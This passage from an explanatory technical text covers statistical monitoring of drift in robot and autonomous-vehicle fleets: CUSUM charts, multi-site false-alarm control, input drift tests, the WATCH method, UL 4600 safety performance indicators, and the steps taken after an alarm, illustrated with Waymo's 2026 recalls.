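Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, calls these virtual and real drift, and adds a third case in which old and new conditions barely overlap. In that case, the old data can't show whether the failure rate has changed, so the only option is to collect new data. This would happen if a fleet that had worked only around trained staff started to encounter visiting lorry drivers. Confusing the cases can waste labelling effort. In one of Oda's simulations, where only the inputs changed, retraining a classifier used 2,000 labelled examples and raised its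 accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

To tell the cases apart, managers can use each week's conditions to calculate how many events to expect. In a week when people are nearby for just over half the hours, the larger fleet should have about 8 events, so a count of 8 is no cause for alarm. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes software that makes a similar adjustment for hospitals, using a model of each patient's risk.

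The amount of operation matters as well as the mix. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 publicly reported driverless-car incidents with California's official records, which include every collision and the miles driven. The number of incidents was flat, but the rate per mile was falling. The official records also showed abrupt changes in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that didn't appear in the public reports.

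### A CUSUM chart for hazardous events

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small signs of a change until they amount to strong evidence. E. S. Page introduced it for industrial quality control. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the general rule, which adds each new observation's log-likelihood ratio to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

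For weekly event counts, let $\mu_0$ be the normal average and $\mu_1$ the average the chart should detect. If $x_t$ events occur in week $t$, the rule becomes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\ln(\mu_1/\mu_0)} .$$

The reference value $k$ for detecting a doubling from 4 events a week to 8 is $4/\ln 2 = 5.77$. Weeks with six or more events raise the sum, and weeks with fewer lower it. Each one-unit increase in the sum doubles the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 100 corresponds to a sum of 6.64. In the table, the rate doubles at the start of week 4.

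| Week (invented) | Events | Sum | Likelihood ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.23 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 7 | 3.46 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 7.69 | 206 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 6, although none of the three counts was very surprising by itself. After a doubling, the sum rises by an average of 2.23 a week, so it should take about 3 weeks to reach 6.64. The average delay when starting from zero is closer to 4 weeks, because the sum usually overshoots the threshold in the final week.

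Halme and Koivunen also give a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm. With a threshold of 100 on the likelihood ratio, that average time is at least 100 observations, or nearly two years of weekly counts.

The reference value $k$ can change with the conditions. If the managers expect $e_t$ events in week $t$, given that week's mix of conditions, they can set $k$ to $1.44\,e_t$. The chart is then tuned to detect a doubling of the rate under the same conditions, and a busy December has little effect on it. But this works only for recorded conditions. If staff switch to dark jackets and nobody records clothing, the chart will show a higher failure rate even though only the conditions changed.

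### How fleet totals hide local drift

One warehouse in the larger invented fleet runs about 300 hours a week and averages 0.12 events a week. If its rate doubles to 0.24, a chart for that site alone, with the same threshold as the fleet chart, takes about 100 weeks to raise an alarm. Both charts need about 30,000 hours of operation to detect a doubling, but the whole fleet runs that many hours in three weeks.

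The fleet chart can't detect the doubling at this site because the fleet's total rises only from 4 to 4.12 events a week. That is far below the reference value of 5.77, so the chart's sum keeps falling back to zero. Even a chart designed to detect a rise from 4 to 4.12 would take about 50 years to do so. A manager who watched only the fleet total could therefore leave people at one warehouse exposed to twice the normal hazard indefinitely.

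Charts detect larger changes sooner. If the site's rate rises tenfold, a chart designed for a tenfold rise should detect it in about three weeks. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) also found that charts detected large changes much sooner than small ones in simulated medical registries, when the charts were set to give a 5 percent chance of a false signal over five years.

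Local drift can also affect particular robots or parts rather than a whole building. In the 96-robot fleet from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which recorded 9,834 episodes in one run, Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most attempts while Robots 6 and 7 mostly failed. *Physical AI* gives the example of a fleet of vial-handling robots whose average performance improves after an update, although robots with one gripper version get worse. It recommends keeping some robots on the previous release for comparison. Both groups then operate in the same weather and season and handle the same stock, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the update.

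### Watching many sites at once

Thirty-three site charts produce more false alarms than one. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that multiplying the threshold by the number of charts restores the original false-alarm guarantee for the whole set. The sites needn't be independent, but each chart's calculation must stay valid given what has happened at the others. That condition could fail if a software fault raised the rate everywhere at once and the managers treated each site's events as separate evidence.

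The table shows how much the correction slows detection. The last two columns give the approximate delay in detecting a change at one site, using a chart designed for a change of that size.

| Threshold on the likelihood ratio | Guarantee across 33 invented sites | Weeks to detect a doubling | Weeks to detect a tenfold rise |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | At least 3 weeks to a false alarm, on average | 99 | 2.7 |
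| 3,300 | At least 100 weeks to a false alarm, on average | 175 | 4.8 |
| 66,000 | At most a 5% chance of acting on a false alarm within 100 weeks | 239 | 6.6 |

The strictest threshold is practical for detecting a tenfold rise in the failure rate, but it is of no use for detecting a doubling, because the expected delay is then longer than the 100 weeks the threshold covers.

A less strict rule lowers the threshold when several sites look bad at the same time. If ten sites qualify, the threshold for each can be a tenth as high. In exchange, the rule limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged sites, relative to how long monitoring lasts, instead of their number. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove that no chart with a finite average time to a false alarm can keep that proportion below 100 percent in every case, because if nothing ever changes and managers wait for the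 first alarm, it is certain to be false, even if it takes 10,000 weeks.

Another option is to add up the site charts' sums and raise an alarm when the total is high. Unlike a chart of the fleet's total count, this prevents unusually quiet sites from cancelling out bad ones, and it works even if the sites change at different times. But it doesn't identify which site changed. Halme and Koivunen compared several methods on 100 simulated data streams and found that the best one depended on how many streams had changed. A company that doesn't know what kind of drift to expect should probably run a fleet chart for shared causes and site charts for local ones.

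Halme and Koivunen also describe a rule for a monitor that can watch only one stream at a time, such as a single auditor reviewing video from 33 warehouses. The auditor stays with one site until its sum either reaches the threshold or returns to zero, then moves to the next. In theory, this is close to optimal when alarms are set to be very rare.

### False alarms from tests on inputs

Changes in operating conditions are much quicker to detect than changes in hazard rates, because every hour provides data. Suppose the share of hours with people nearby rises from 20 to 30 percent at a hypothetical site. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 100 would need about 160 independent observations to detect the change. Even if each eight-hour robot shift counts as only one observation, the site would collect enough in four to five weeks. Detecting a doubling of its hazard rate would take 100 weeks.

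But frequent checks bring many false alarms. If the larger fleet tested ten attributes at each of its 33 sites every day, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per test, it would average 16 or 17 false alarms a day. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the 330 tests, would cut this to about one every 20 days but would also make small changes harder to detect.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms in simulated monitoring over 30 days. The data were census records with 14 attributes, and each day's batch came from the same distribution as the reference data, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in industry, performed worst. It sorts values into bins and compares the share $a_b$ of new records in bin $b$ with the reference share $r_b$:

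$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (a_b-r_b)\ln\frac{a_b}{r_b}.$$

Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. That fell to 12 days with 150 records, 1.6 with 200 and none with 300. Chance alone explains much of this pattern. When nothing has changed, PSI averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of records. For ten bins and 50 records that is 0.18, just below the threshold, so with 14 attributes at least one is likely to exceed it.

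The other four detectors raised far fewer false alarms, but some were poor at detecting real changes. When Singh shifted people's ages in the data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected drift on up to 90 percent of the days that had it. The kernel-based test MMD detected it on almost none of those days, so its low false-alarm rate has little value.

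Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms. The detailed results don't support this, because they are identical with and without the correction at every batch size. One MMD test a day at the 5 percent level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but MMD averaged about 0.2. The corrected level of about 0.7 percent would give that average, so both sets of results may have used the correction. The PSI results don't depend on the correction.

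Requiring several tests to agree can reduce false alarms. Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, monitored the software behind an automated valet parking system with three drift detectors. Their system raises an alarm only when all three detect drift, and two of them require at least 40 percent of the measurements to have changed. This rule suits a software update that affects many measurements at once. After one such update, the F1 score of their fault detection fell from 0.69 to 0.52, and retraining raised it to 0.65. In a warehouse, the same rule could miss a dangerous change in a single attribute, such as a floor becoming much glossier.

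### Telling mild changes from harmful ones

A test on inputs alone can't show whether a change matters. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also uses outcomes. Its example is a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from patients' ages. An influx of young adults is harmless because the program has seen many of them and their risk is easy to predict. An influx of much older patients may be harmful, and so may a new microbe that is especially severe in children, even if the patients' ages don't change.

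The method gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the size of the prediction error. It then calculates a conformal p-value, the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As in the sequential tests for a new site, an imaginary gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets that something has changed. After each p-value $p_t$, the capital becomes

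$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left[1+\epsilon_t(p_t-0.5)\right],$$

where the gambler chooses $\epsilon_t$ from −1, 0 and 1 before seeing $p_t$. (The full method spreads the capital over several such strategies.) This capital is a conformal test martingale. As with the earlier tests, managers can check it as often as they like. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent.

An ordinary martingale of this kind also raises an alarm for harmless changes, so WATCH runs two. The first monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the second starts reweighting the old scores to match the new mix of cases, and raises an alarm only if the new scores are still surprising.

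| Inputs changed? | Scores surprising after any reweighting? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild change in conditions, no alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Conditions too different for reweighting |
| No | Yes | Different outcomes under the same conditions |

Prinster and colleagues tested how quickly WATCH detects the last kind of change on data about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. Detection took about 115, 190 and 170 observations on average, respectively. A method that tracked errors directly, with the same 1 percent limit on false alarms, took between 475 and 813.

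Hazardous events in a warehouse are too rare for this method. The larger invented fleet would take more than six months to record 115 of them. But a robot could compare its predicted and actual braking distance every time it met someone, and might collect 115 comparisons within days. These comparisons would be useful only if late braking leads to hazardous events.

The guarantee also assumes that a new observation can depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. A robot that has just met someone may be likely to meet the same person again a minute later, which would break this assumption. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after finding that earlier versions had omitted the assumption, and they state that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

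Oda tested a reimplementation of WATCH with less consistent results. It detected one kind of abrupt change within 34 to 51 observations, but missed three of five changes of a subtler kind and took 821 and 5,506 observations to find the other two. Oda's own method made no errors in 40 runs, but its detection delays were 500 to 1,650 observations. These tests used simple simulated data and Oda's version of WATCH, so they don't show which method would work better on robots. Both methods also need prompt outcome data. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 observations, detection of real drift came 1,000 observations later.

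### Safety performance indicators

An alarm is of little use unless someone has decided what it would mean. UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous products to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to link their monitoring to the safety case, the structured argument that the product is safe for a given use. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post, defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold that is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument. Ride smoothness wouldn't normally qualify, because no safety claim depends on it.

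Some violations are visible only across a fleet. If a developer allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the expected one, so detecting too many requires the whole fleet's record.

According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. Developers also need leading indicators, which give a warning before serious harm occurs. The table gives examples for the larger invented fleet, with invented thresholds.

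| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Threshold | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet's hazard rate has not doubled | CUSUM of weekly events | Likelihood ratio of 100 | Lagging |
| Robots brake in time at every site | CUSUM of emergency stops within 3 m of a person | Likelihood ratio of 3,300 | Leading |
| Each site is as busy as planned | Share of hours with people nearby | 10 points above plan for four weeks | Leading |
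| Staff report hazardous events | Share of audited events they reported | Below 80% | Leading |

Leading indicators can greatly reduce the delay in detecting drift at a single site. If emergency stops are 30 times as common as hazardous events and double when the hazard rate does, a chart of the site's emergency stops would detect the change in about 6 weeks instead of 175. But emergency stops may not rise with the hazard rate. A policy that no longer recognises people in dark jackets would make fewer emergency stops and hit more people, so a fall in emergency stops should also prompt an investigation.

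An SPI can stay within its threshold even when its claim is false, so Ratiu and colleagues suggest second-level indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. One would detect any loss that no lower-level SPI had warned of. In the larger invented fleet, a serious collision at a site with no earlier warnings would mean that the managers had chosen poor leading indicators.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm's threshold reflects how unlikely the data would be if nothing had changed, but it doesn't identify the cause of the alarm. The managers should write down the order of steps to take before the first alarm occurs. If the possible injury is severe, they should slow or stop the robots immediately, before taking the other steps. At the doubled rate, each week of delay results in about four extra events in the larger invented fleet.

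The first step after an alarm is to confirm that the failure rate has really changed. A new force sensor, a stricter definition or a safety campaign that makes staff report more events can raise the recorded rate even if the robots behave as before. Auditing hours from before and after the alarm would reveal this, as would checking that the site still counts exposure in the same way.

Next, the managers localise the drift by splitting the events by site, robot, policy version, hardware and operating condition. Suppose the larger invented fleet has had 24 events in the last three weeks instead of the usual 12, and five of them were at one warehouse. If the rate had doubled everywhere, the chance that any of the 33 warehouses would have five or more is about 3 percent, which suggests a local cause. But splitting the data in enough ways will eventually produce a suspicious group by luck, so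 the managers should check the suspected cause against new events or direct tests before they rely on it.

They then restrict the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude the suspected conditions. Ratiu and colleagues list lower speeds, closed areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. They also warn that a restriction may come too late or be too weak. For a faulty gripper version, *Physical AI* recommends halting the rollout and taking the affected robots off the work schedule.

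An operator may have to restrict one operating condition across its whole fleet, as Waymo's freeway service shows. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several drove into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). All the recalled cars had the fault, although the incidents had happened in only two areas. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth that had tried to pass a police car slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

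The ban applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States while it evaluated the cars' performance. It continued driving on city streets (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). Until then it had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A nationwide restriction makes sense for a software fault, because cars in Miami and Austin could make the same mistake even if they hadn't yet. Waymo also recalled its software over closed freeway lanes and over police hand signals, and the recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

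After a repair, the managers retest before they lift the restriction. Waymo had also recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars drove past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. This is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but showing that it had no effect would require knowing how often the cars met school buses before and after it.

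Retesting one warehouse by counting events is slow. With the sequential test used for site F, showing that a rate has returned to 0.4 events per 1,000 hours from 0.8 takes about 24,000 operating hours on average. The larger invented fleet works that many hours in two and a half weeks, but one of its warehouses would need about 81 weeks. Engineers should therefore recreate the conditions that caused the problem and measure something they can observe often, such as braking distance. They can then widen the ODD in steps. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA) proposes five stages for driverless cars, with limits on fleet size, area, hours and weather. An operator moves to the next stage only if measures such as collisions and unplanned stops are good enough.

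Retraining isn't always the right response to drift. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared rules for updating a model that predicts loan defaults. Choosing each year's action based on the amount of drift and the model's measured performance cost about 73 percent less than retraining every year, with a modest loss of accuracy. Robot operators have another reason to retrain selectively, because each retrained policy needs new evidence about its failure rate.

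Finally, the managers decide which old data still count. The answer depends on the cause.

| Cause of the alarm (invented fleet) | What to do with the old data |
|---|---|
| More people nearby, same rate in each condition | Keep all of it and reweight |
| New floor coating at one site | Keep the other sites' data, and set aside that site's earlier data unless someone removes the coating |
| New policy version | Discount it, or count it in full if the company restores the old version |
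| Staff now report more events | Keep it, but correct the old rate upwards |
| Unknown | Discount it wherever the change might apply |

The dividing line between old and new data should be the date of the change, which is usually earlier than the alarm. A CUSUM chart can be used to estimate this date, because the change probably began soon after the sum was last at zero. In the worked example, the sum last left zero in week 4, so the events from weeks 4 to 6 belong with the new data. However, the counts from week 7 onwards will give a less biased estimate of the new rate, because an alarm is more likely when chance has raised the counts in the weeks before it.
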